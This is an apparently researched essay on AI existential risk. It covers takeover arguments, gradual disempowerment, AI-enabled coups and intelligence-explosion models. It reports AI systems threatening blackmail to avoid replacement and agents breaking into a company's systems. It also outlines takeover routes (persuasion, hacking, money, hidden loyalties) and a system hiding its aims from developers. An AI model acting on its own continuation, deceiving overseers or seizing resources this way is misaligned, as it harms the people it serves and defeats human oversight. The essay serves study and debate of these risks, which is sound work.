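Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that greater intelligence would bring power so easily. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can buy drinks from the other side of the world. His advantage comes from things that other people discovered and built, and from institutions that help strangers cooperate. Even with the brilliant John von Neumann working on the Manhattan Project, it took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the atomic bomb.

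This is a good argument against the idea that one system slightly cleverer than a person could outdo a whole society. It is weaker against the idea that a large population of AI systems could. Grace herself guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. She thinks that AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could, which leaves a vast range in between. Whether AI systems could take over would also depend on how much of their work went towards their own aims rather than the tasks people had given them.

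An AI system could use **persuasion** to get people to act for it, perhaps without their knowing what they were helping with. Carlsmith mentions payment, promises, deception, ideological appeals and blackmail, and a system might also try to influence elections or weaken trust in institutions. Grace describes a possible world in which AI can improve only a little on human skill, and people soon develop resistance to much better advertisements. She guesses that AI could improve on it a lot, though she doesn't think this is obvious. Suspicion might be a stronger limit, since people who knew that an AI system was seeking power would have reason to distrust anything it told them.

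**Hacking could** give an AI system money, secret information and more computers. If the system copied itself to an unknown number of machines around the world, people might find it very hard to remove. But Carlsmith points out that success would depend on the defences in place at the time, not today's. Defenders might have capable AI too. Compute might also be scarce and closely watched in an economy that relied on AI, and a system trained in a huge data centre might need another one to improve itself.

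**Money** could pay for computers and workers, and an AI system could get it by stealing, investing or selling services. But Grace notes that the income from an AI system's legitimate work normally goes to the system's owner. If the law doesn't let AI systems own property, a system would need to operate through a person or a company, which would give investigators something to trace.

These three routes reinforce each other. An AI system can use stolen money to pay for help, and people it has persuaded can open accounts or provide passwords. These steps can happen quickly because they mostly involve moving information. Parts of a plan that depended on the physical world would be slower.

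Experiments take time, and Carlsmith accepts that some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and repeated trials. Better planning could reduce the number of trials, but it would not make cells grow faster. Factories are even harder to hide. A plant that makes advanced computer chips costs billions of dollars and needs specialised equipment that suppliers would have to deliver. A system could take over existing plants instead of building its own, but it would then need the people who run them to keep coming to work.

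That dependence on people, which the RAND team also identified, may be the most important limit. Carlsmith thinks automation could remove it, because an AI system could much more easily control factories, vehicles and weapons that run without people. More of the world's infrastructure may run that way by the time dangerous systems exist. General-purpose robots would matter especially, since a system that controlled them could use them to build other things.

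A takeover could happen before full automation, however. People often work for organisations whose owners they have never met, and they might keep working for an AI system that paid them well or seemed to be legally in charge. Carlsmith thinks an AI system could gain power largely through peaceful means, by selling goods and services that people want. It would then need force only if people tried to take that power back. In an open conflict, it might have backup copies and be immune to biological weapons, while people would have the advantage of infrastructure built for human use.

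### Grace's objections and the replies

Grace also questions the earlier steps, including the claim that advanced AI systems would have goals that make power attractive. She thinks many useful systems would have much weaker goals than the perfect maximiser people often imagine, which looks for every possible way to bring about some outcome. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge collection of simple reactions, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make houses tidy. A more sophisticated system might plan to increase Walmart's profits as a good manager would, and never consider taking over the world to do it. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways, and buyers of AI might feel the same.

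Carlsmith replies that a system can be dangerous without being a perfect maximiser. His argument requires only that systems plan, understand the value of power and sometimes seek it. He thinks developers will want systems that can plan because planning is useful for so many tasks, and that planning might also emerge unintentionally in training. Bales and colleagues mention an early example, Auto-GPT, which gave ChatGPT internet access and other tools so that it could pursue goals. They also report the researcher Eric Drexler's opposing view that people can build advanced AI without such goals. Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously enough to put a 20 per cent chance on his second premise being false. His reply shows that weak goals do not guarantee safety, but Grace is right that "goal-directed" covers systems with very different levels of danger.

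She also objects that **small differences in values may do little harm**. People disagree about what matters, so human values cover a range, and an AI system could miss its target slightly and still fall within that range. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving one component out of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answers that a drawing of a face also looks wrong without a nose, but AI image generators rarely leave it out. Systems that learn from many examples make different mistakes from people who write a list from memory.

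The main reply is that a system can learn what people value without adopting those values. A good model of human preferences would help a system care for people, but it would be just as useful for deceiving them. Developers mostly see behaviour, and a system that cares about people could behave the same way during training as one that is deceiving them. Grace acknowledges that if training produces a system that only pretends to share our values, its real aims could be almost anything. Her objection therefore works well against the claim that every small error is fatal, but it leaves open how often training would produce a large error that looks like a success.

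Grace's broadest objection is that the argument seems to apply equally to corporations. Large companies pursue goals that differ from those of society, can do things no individual could do, and try to gain power. If these facts were enough for an existential catastrophe, companies should already have caused one. They do cause serious harm, but governments and other organisations have so far kept it within limits. If some special feature of companies explains this, she says, proponents of the argument about AI ought to identify that feature and show that AI lacks it.

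Carlsmith suggests one difference between companies and AI systems in a footnote. Companies consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them. An employee can refuse an order, report a crime or leave. A company made up entirely of AI systems would have none of these internal checks, and it could expand by copying its staff. This argument works well for a future economy in which AI has replaced most workers, but much less well for the period before that, when an AI system would depend on people almost as much as a company does. The comparison with corporations therefore raises the question of whether an AI system could keep people cooperating until automation meant it no longer needed them.

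### Early steps that have already happened

Researchers have seen AI systems do some of what the first part of a takeover would involve. *Agentic Misalignment* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies and gave them access to email. Some models threatened to reveal an executive's affair when they learned that he planned to replace them. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no similar case in real use. The experiment shows that current training does not reliably prevent such behaviour, but not how often it would happen in an ordinary office.

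In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI confirmed in a technical report the following month. The incident makes it harder to dismiss unauthorised access to real organisations as science fiction. In Carlsmith's terms it was a warning shot, though it caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage in his fourth premise. It also did not test whether the agents could carry out the later steps of taking power, such as supporting themselves financially, running power stations and factories, or staying in control once people knew about them and tried to shut them down.

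Even some of the people most worried about AI distinguish between present and future systems. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He considers the risk from present models low, but he worries about a future superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, and he says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning one.

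More incidents would strengthen the case for the early steps, but fewer would be hard to interpret. Developers might have learned to build safer systems, or, as Carlsmith warns, the systems might have become better at recognising which attempts would fail. If the understanding that makes power attractive to a system also helps it avoid getting caught, the problem could be clearly visible for only a short time. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need ways to examine a system's aims directly, as well as its behaviour when it may know that people are watching.

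## Could humans lose power without an AI seizing it?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower way for humans to lose power, in which AI systems need not act against people's wishes as they would in a takeover. Companies, governments and consumers choose AI because it is cheaper or better than human work. Each choice makes sense to the people making it, but together the choices leave humanity unable to influence its own institutions. The argument requires neither a secret plan nor a sudden jump in what AI can do.

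### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so a government or company that treats them badly enough will eventually stop functioning. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Even governments that seized property or committed genocide needed people to carry out their orders.

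People earn money by producing things and spend it on what they want, so companies have a reason to make what people want. Wages have accounted for about 60 per cent of the US economy for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. If AI could do nearly all intellectual work, there might be few jobs left to move to. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete, so rising wages would not refute the argument.

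*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, adds an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. Companies still need some people during that stage, and those people still have bargaining power.

Governments depend on citizens for taxes, administration and military service. They had a reason to build schools because they needed educated workers, and a reason to extend political rights because they needed willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could provide the revenue, do the paperwork and replace many of the police.

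The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing for people to adopt them. A harmful ideology can spread widely, but if it destroys its followers, nobody is left to pass it on. AI systems that produced and consumed culture could keep such an ideology going without human followers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, these became training data, and a few lines of instruction could later make other companies' models behave similarly. This is weak evidence that a harmful culture could survive without people, because the harm was small and people did most of the spreading.

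Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run companies can outbid them for land and energy.

### Why one institution might not correct another

Governments can regulate AI companies that become too powerful, and voters can replace governments that fail to do so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions can also influence each other in ways that work against the public. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies that controlled much of the economy could spend far more on lobbying, and favourable laws would then increase their profits. If AI also produced most news and entertainment, people might find it harder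 to organise against these companies.

Some remedies would give governments more power over their citizens. A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, which would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. A government with the power to protect people from harmful AI-made culture could also decide what they were allowed to hear. Protecting people's incomes is therefore not enough to protect their influence, though these examples do not show that correction is impossible.

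### What happens when a state no longer needs its workers

A hypothetical democracy gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's work and 20 per cent from taxes on company profits. AI then takes over most jobs. Total revenue doubles, but only 10 per cent of it now comes from people's work. The table shows how much revenue the government would lose under two kinds of pressure, counting only the tax directly affected.

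| Event | Revenue lost before AI | Revenue lost after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all human work stops in a strike | 40% | 5% |
| Half of all company profits move abroad | 10% | 45% |

At first, few people complain, because the government pays everyone more than most people used to earn. But its incentives have changed. Spending on schools used to come back as tax from better-paid workers, but now it doesn't. Spending on power stations for data centres brings in more revenue. Data centre operators buy up land and electricity, so households pay more for both.

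An opposition party promises to restrict the AI industry and wins an election. But restrictions would reduce the payments voters live on, and the largest companies threaten to leave for neighbouring countries, which would welcome them, so the new government drops most of its promise. It also replaces soldiers, police officers and tax officials with AI, because its rivals are doing the same and the replacements work well.

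Years later, another government cuts the payments and postpones an election. Citizens march and go on strike, but the strike costs the government only a twentieth of its revenue, and there are no human police officers to refuse its orders. The election never takes place. Every AI system in this story has done what its owner asked. Someone in government still had to decide not to hold the election, but by then the usual reasons to hold it had disappeared.

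### How far the comparison with oil states goes

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as a real example of their mechanism. Citizens who pay little tax become less involved in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep powerful families and the army loyal.

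*Position* (2026), a paper on the economic risks of AI, applies the same reasoning. It urges governments to introduce a token tax on the small units of text that AI models process, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early makes sense, but the tax would make governments more dependent on AI for revenue, so it could protect people's incomes while weakening their political position.

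Oil does not determine a country's politics. Norway was a democracy when it discovered oil and is still one, while many authoritarian oil states were authoritarian before they discovered it. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue, at least while the country still needs its people for most other things.

The comparison with oil states understates the danger in two ways. First, oil states depend on people in ways that a highly automated state would not. In 1978 striking oil workers in Iran cut off much of the Shah's income and helped to bring him down. If an AI industry ran and repaired itself, no workers could do the same. Second, oil states exist alongside countries that need their own citizens, and those countries can shelter exiles or refuse to trade. If every major economy ran on AI, nobody could rely on such outside help.

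The comparison with oil may also be wrong about who would hold power. Oil lies under land that a government controls, but AI profits may belong to companies that can move abroad. The owners of AI might then become more powerful than the government and make the important decisions themselves.

### When smaller harms accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow route, which ends in collapse. She defines a decisive risk as the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or irreversible decline. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total.

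Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have made people distrust the news, governments watch their citizens constantly, and badly secured household devices let criminals into larger networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

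A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligence that can reach almost every part of society. In Kasirzadeh's alternative, many AI systems cause separate problems that make each other worse. She therefore recommends both central control over the most advanced systems and a network of regulators who share information about smaller harms, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

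Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh points out that the modern world is far more interconnected. Covid-19 showed how quickly a local problem can become global. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent.

### How a small group could use AI to take power

People can also use AI to take power deliberately. The officers who overthrew Chile's government in 1973 needed thousands of soldiers to obey them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need and allow a very small group, or even one person, to carry out a coup, including in an established democracy.

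"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The leader of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later help the leader take over. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons research and political strategy.

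This route depends on who can give orders to AI, so Davidson and his co-authors propose remedies that address that control. They say developers should build systems that refuse to help with a coup. Developers should also let auditors search for secret loyalties and give several institutions access to the best models. Governments, they say, should buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, so that a single hidden loyalty could not affect all of it.

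A coup, unlike gradual disempowerment, is deliberate and could happen quickly. But gradual automation would make a coup easier. In the invented democracy, the government had automated its police and army for ordinary reasons long before anyone used them against the public.

After such a coup, a few people would still have power, so humanity would not have lost control to AI. But nearly everyone would have lost their influence, and the regime might last unusually long. Dictators normally have to worry that generals will change sides and that successors will change policy. Loyal AI could prevent generals from changing sides, and it might enforce a dead ruler's instructions on his successors.

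A commenter on the *AI-Enabled Coups* page of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, adds that a human coup could easily turn into an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to supervise those systems. If the systems handed over power as instructed, that would at least be a sign that they were aligned with the plotters.

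### Would people reverse course?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both slow scenarios leave out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that they include the processes that make matters worse but almost none that would slow them down. Kasirzadeh does mention citizens resisting surveillance, but in her account governments respond with more of it. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

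He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and China's government can tightly control how companies use AI. A permanent, worldwide loss of power would have to happen despite these differences.

This is a serious gap in the original argument and makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed or that the future would be much safer. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. He also expects some people to defend AI because their jobs or incomes depend on it, and thinks fear of what AI might become could cause major conflict before the technology arrives.

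Voters would keep their formal powers for some time. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. It adds that AI systems might be less inclined than people to cut back their work when taxed, since they may have no use for leisure. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to advise them, write laws and explain what those laws meant. Voters would be best able to prevent this early on, when they would have the least reason to object because AI might be making them richer.

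Legal ownership might not keep owners in control of AI companies, because those who insisted on approving every decision would fall behind if faster companies let AI decide. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy was rich at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. This example supports a claim about losing influence more than one about survival, since the aristocrats lost power to other people and many of their families remained wealthy.

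Governments could restrict AI, but a country that did so alone might end up with a smaller economy and a weaker army than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful countries would then be those whose people had lost the most influence. They see most limits on AI as temporary measures that would work only with international cooperation, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

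*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic, and asks why people could not deal with these problems as they appeared. By the time a takeover or a coup becomes obvious, it may be too late, but a slow loss of influence should give people longer to respond. The essay also gives a rough guess that some of the proposed routes are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. That figure is one person's judgement, but the point about time is a good one, because people in the invented democracy could have kept human police officers at any time before the last ones left.

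There is little direct evidence either way. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Gradual Disempowerment* wished the paper had offered more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. *Who's in Charge?* examines how people use AI now, but it studies a different problem, in which relying on a chatbot distorts someone's view of reality or their judgements about what matters. Such cases could be common even if voters and workers had lost no power.

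### Would the loss be permanent?

The route that Sienicki and Sienicki describe ends with people losing every realistic way to restore their influence. This last stage has the least evidence.

Lost skills could make it hard for people to stop relying on AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that organisations which replace junior staff with AI also stop training the experts who would later check and maintain their systems. After a few decades, a country that wanted to do without AI might find that nobody knew how. Reversing course could then be slow and expensive, but people can relearn skills if they have time and access to the necessary knowledge.

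Automated force would be a much stronger barrier, because it could stop people from trying. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could predict unrest and prevent it before protesters gained any influence. But either people or AI systems would have to control that force. If people controlled it, they might quarrel or decide to share power again, and permanent rule would require something like the lasting dictatorship that could follow a coup. If AI systems controlled it and ignored human orders, the gradual process would have ended in a takeover.

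A third possibility is that everyone with power would like to change course, but nobody can do so first without falling behind their competitors. This is closest to the original argument. The deadlock would be permanent only if the competitors never reached an agreement and none of them ever won.

Some researchers think the process could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that kills everyone, through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He expects industries to automate until together they can sustain an economy without people. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say only that extinction is plausible. If the economy didn't need people, there would be no commercial reason to keep them alive, but everyone would die only if whoever controlled the economy also let food and energy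 run out, or started a war that nobody survived.

### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Humans could lose power even if AI systems do what they are told, depending on whose wishes the systems follow. A company could use an obedient system to replace its workers, and a general could use one to help with a coup. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning each system with its developer or user is not enough to prevent humans from losing power.

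*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that giving decisions to AI need not be a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could themselves, so refusing its help could be a serious mistake. Someone who hires a good lawyer usually gains influence over a case, even though the lawyer makes many of the decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this, since their proposals include AI delegates that would represent people's interests. Such delegates could explain complicated laws, notice when officials broke a promise and help millions of people agree on what to demand. But the delegates would also need something to bargain with, and in the invented democracy even a very well organised strike would cost the government only 5 per cent of its revenue.

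AI police and soldiers that refused unlawful orders would be a more direct safeguard, because a government could not use them to cancel an election. They would replace human officers who might have refused such orders. Somebody would have to insist on this safeguard before the government bought them, while it still needed human officers and had to listen to its voters.

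## What must be true for self-improvement to become explosive?

Humans could lose power gradually even if AI progress never sped up. The classic argument, however, requires a system that improves itself so quickly that people have little time to respond. Better AI can do more research, but each new improvement may be harder to find than the last. Whether progress explodes depends on which effect is stronger.

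### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the contest with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, defines optimisation power as the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance as the difficulty of doing so. At first, human researchers supply nearly all the optimisation power. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence.

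Suppose optimisation power is proportional to intelligence. How intelligence grows then depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows by a constant percentage each year. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows by a constant amount each year. The percentage growth rate rises only if recalcitrance falls.

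Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, and moderate if it lasted months or years. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* thought his case for speed was too qualitative, because effort on many kinds of project increases all the time and none of them takes over the world. Bostrom had suggested that a new human-level system might improve quickly by reading the whole internet or by moving to more computers, but commenters expected developers to have used up these easy gains long before that point. They were largely right about reading, since developers have trained today's models heavily on internet data.

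### The standard model

To replace these qualitative claims with something measurable, researchers have borrowed a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research produces new ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI. Leaving aside the compute that experiments use, their equation is

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × L^λ

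- A is the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much work of the same standard.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising.
- L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
- λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
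- φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 1, a team of constant size improves A by the same percentage every year. If it is below 1, the percentage falls over time, because the team finds the easiest ideas first.

L^λ corresponds to Bostrom's optimisation power, and 1/(θ × A^φ) to his recalcitrance. Whitfill and Wu think φ is unlikely to be above 1. If it were, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

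Now suppose a company builds an AI system that can fully replace its human researchers. The company has a fixed amount of compute for running copies of the system. When A doubles, each copy needs half as much compute, so the company can run twice as many. Human researchers soon make up a negligible share of the workforce, and L is then proportional to A. With k as the constant of proportion, L = kA, and the equation becomes

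dA/dt = θ × A^φ × (kA)^λ = θk^λ × A^(φ + λ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the speed of improvement as a proportion of the current level:

growth rate = θk^λ × A^(φ + λ − 1)

The growth rate rises with A if the exponent is above zero. That requires φ + λ to be above 1, or equivalently λ to be above 1 − φ. If φ is below 1, the condition fits into a single number, the returns to research effort:

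r = λ ÷ (1 − φ)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the same condition, writing β for 1 − φ. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead uses r for the exponent φ + λ. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but generally differ elsewhere. For example, if λ is 1, an r of 1.5 here is 1.33 in Ord's notation.

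After A doubles, keeping its growth rate steady takes 2^(1/r) times as much labour, and automation supplies twice as much. At r = 1.5, labour must grow about 1.6-fold, so automation supplies more than enough and growth speeds up. At r = 0.7, labour must grow about 2.7-fold, so growth slows down even though the AI workforce is getting bigger.

### Why exponential growth is not enough

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, which can be slow, as in a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest a year. In the model, A grows exponentially if r = 1, and every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage keeps rising and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, A still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

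AI helps to improve AI in all three cases. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a feedback loop does not by itself imply runaway growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply this point to Good's confident prediction of an explosion, which may not follow if ideas become harder to find or something else holds the loop back. They call exponential growth a "knife-edge" because the slightest change in the strength of the feedback would make the growth rate rise or fall.

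Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. The table shows what happens if r stays constant. Ten doublings multiply A by 1,024.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th | Total for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | 87 months | nearly 27 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 3 weeks | 26 months |

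At r = 0.7, φ is about −0.43. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.43), or about 0.74, so the next doubling takes about 1.35 times as long. At r = 1.5, φ is about 0.33, and each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. In that case the lengths shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total:

6 ÷ (1 − 0.79) ≈ 29 months

(The calculation uses the unrounded ratio, 0.7937.) The formula therefore has A reaching infinity about 29 months after full automation.

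However, r measures only whether progress speeds up, not how fast it is to begin with. If the first doubling took five years, an r of 1.5 would need about 24 years to reach the same point, too slow to count as a fast takeoff. If the first doubling took one month, algorithms would become 32 times better in about ten months even at r = 0.7. A self-sustaining explosion requires faster-than-exponential growth, but a large enough jump in speed when research is automated could produce years of progress in months without it. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden therefore model the initial speed-up separately from the returns to research in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025).

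### What would end the acceleration

No real system can reach the infinity in the formula, because a fixed set of computers can't do an unlimited amount of work. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because progress will run into computational and physical limits. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and hardware has a maximum speed. In the example with r = 1.5, the twentieth doubling would take just over two days, while training a leading model can currently take three months or more.

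The model can still be useful. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of food, and an exponential curve describes their early growth well. Ord argues that a hyperbolic curve could likewise fit part of an intelligence explosion before the curve failed. The important question is how much AI would improve before that point.

He lists several ceilings that could end the growth. The best possible algorithms for neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI, might still perform far worse than some other approach could. Silicon chips also have limits. Training data might lack information about whole areas of life, especially knowledge that people seldom put into words. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn new facts, and could not predict every chaotic system. An explosion might therefore stop well short of the almost all-knowing machine that people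 sometimes imagine.

Davidson and Houlden include the distance to the limits of software in their model, and it greatly affects the result. In the example with r = 1.5, a ceiling five doublings away would end the process after about 20 months, with algorithms 32 times better than at the start. With the same r and a ceiling 20 doublings away, the formula would give an improvement of more than a millionfold in 29 months.

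### Ord's results on the shapes growth can take

In the standard model, anything that grows faster than exponentially also reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this happens because the equation uses a power of A. If the speed of improvement were proportional to A × log(A) instead, A would outgrow every exponential curve but still be finite at every date. For example, it might square every year, rising from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

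That exception is narrow, but Ord finds a much wider one when he accounts for how long each round of improvement takes. A person or AI system must design, train and test a successor before it can contribute to further progress. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. The standard equation leaves it out by treating progress as continuous, as though every small advance immediately helped to produce the next.

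His main result, which he calls the Singularity Theorem, concerns growth that happens in such rounds. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of the rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the improvements they produce. Then A reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

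Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then and A grows without limit over those rounds.

Suppose the first round takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into four years, and A becomes infinite even if each round improves it by the same small amount. If every round takes three months instead, A never becomes infinite, however large the improvements are. A can also stay finite when each round is shorter than the last. For example, if the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, so infinitely many rounds never fit into a finite time.

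Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but developing a better way to train the model takes months, and building a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore expects that even if growth becomes faster than exponential, it probably won't be on course to reach infinity in a finite time. This expectation is a judgement about engineering, unlike the theorem, which has been proved.

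An explosion could still happen if there were a minimum generation time. Suppose that, in the earlier example with r = 1.5, no doubling can take less than a month. The acceleration would end after about two years, when the algorithms would be 256 times better. A would then double every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 each year.

Ord describes a similar path. Progress is exponential while humans do the research, then accelerates as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time stops falling, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate and eventually levels off near some ceiling. He warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year and bring many of the same dangers.

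The paper also implies that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether an explosion is coming, because the relationship between A and its growth may change later. Suppose a good measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that. Growth would be faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, the measure would remain finite at every date. Ord still counts strong measured returns as some evidence for an explosion and weak ones as some evidence against it. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

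### Does A measure intelligence?

The derivation of r is based on how many copies of an AI researcher a company can run. More efficient algorithms increase that number, but they do not necessarily make any of the copies cleverer. Ord therefore says that this kind of model describes an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

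Chan and colleagues consider a second version, in which better algorithms produce a more capable system from the same training compute. They get the same formula by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, but call that assumption "potentially questionable". Whitfill and Wu face the same problem, because in their model an explosion in A implies an explosion in the number of AI systems, but implies an explosion in intelligence only if AI keeps getting more intelligent without limit as effective training compute grows.

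Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating the number of researchers as a substitute for their quality. Under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible. He separates efficiency, which is how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Each has its own returns, and the lower of the two decides the outcome. If efficiency had returns of 2 and capability only 0.8, for example, progress would eventually slow because a huge number of automated researchers would be waiting for humans to finish the tasks that AI could not do.

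Even if everyone agreed on what intelligence is, they would still have to choose a scale for measuring it. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen by similar amounts each year, so researchers often describe their improvement as linear. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord shows that taking the logarithm of a measure can turn faster-than-exponential growth into slower growth, though a measure that becomes infinite will still do so on the logarithmic scale.

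However, some infinities mean very little. If a machine's error rate falls to zero, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but this only means that it now gets everything right. Ord thinks the same could happen with the time horizon, a popular measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be bad at learning new skills.

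### Would r stay constant?

The table assumes that r stays constant through ten doublings, but there is no particular reason why it should. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the feedback to change, and point out that a period of self-sustaining acceleration could be temporary. A shortage of compute, data or human judgement could weaken the feedback, but it could also strengthen before full automation as AI takes over a growing share of research.

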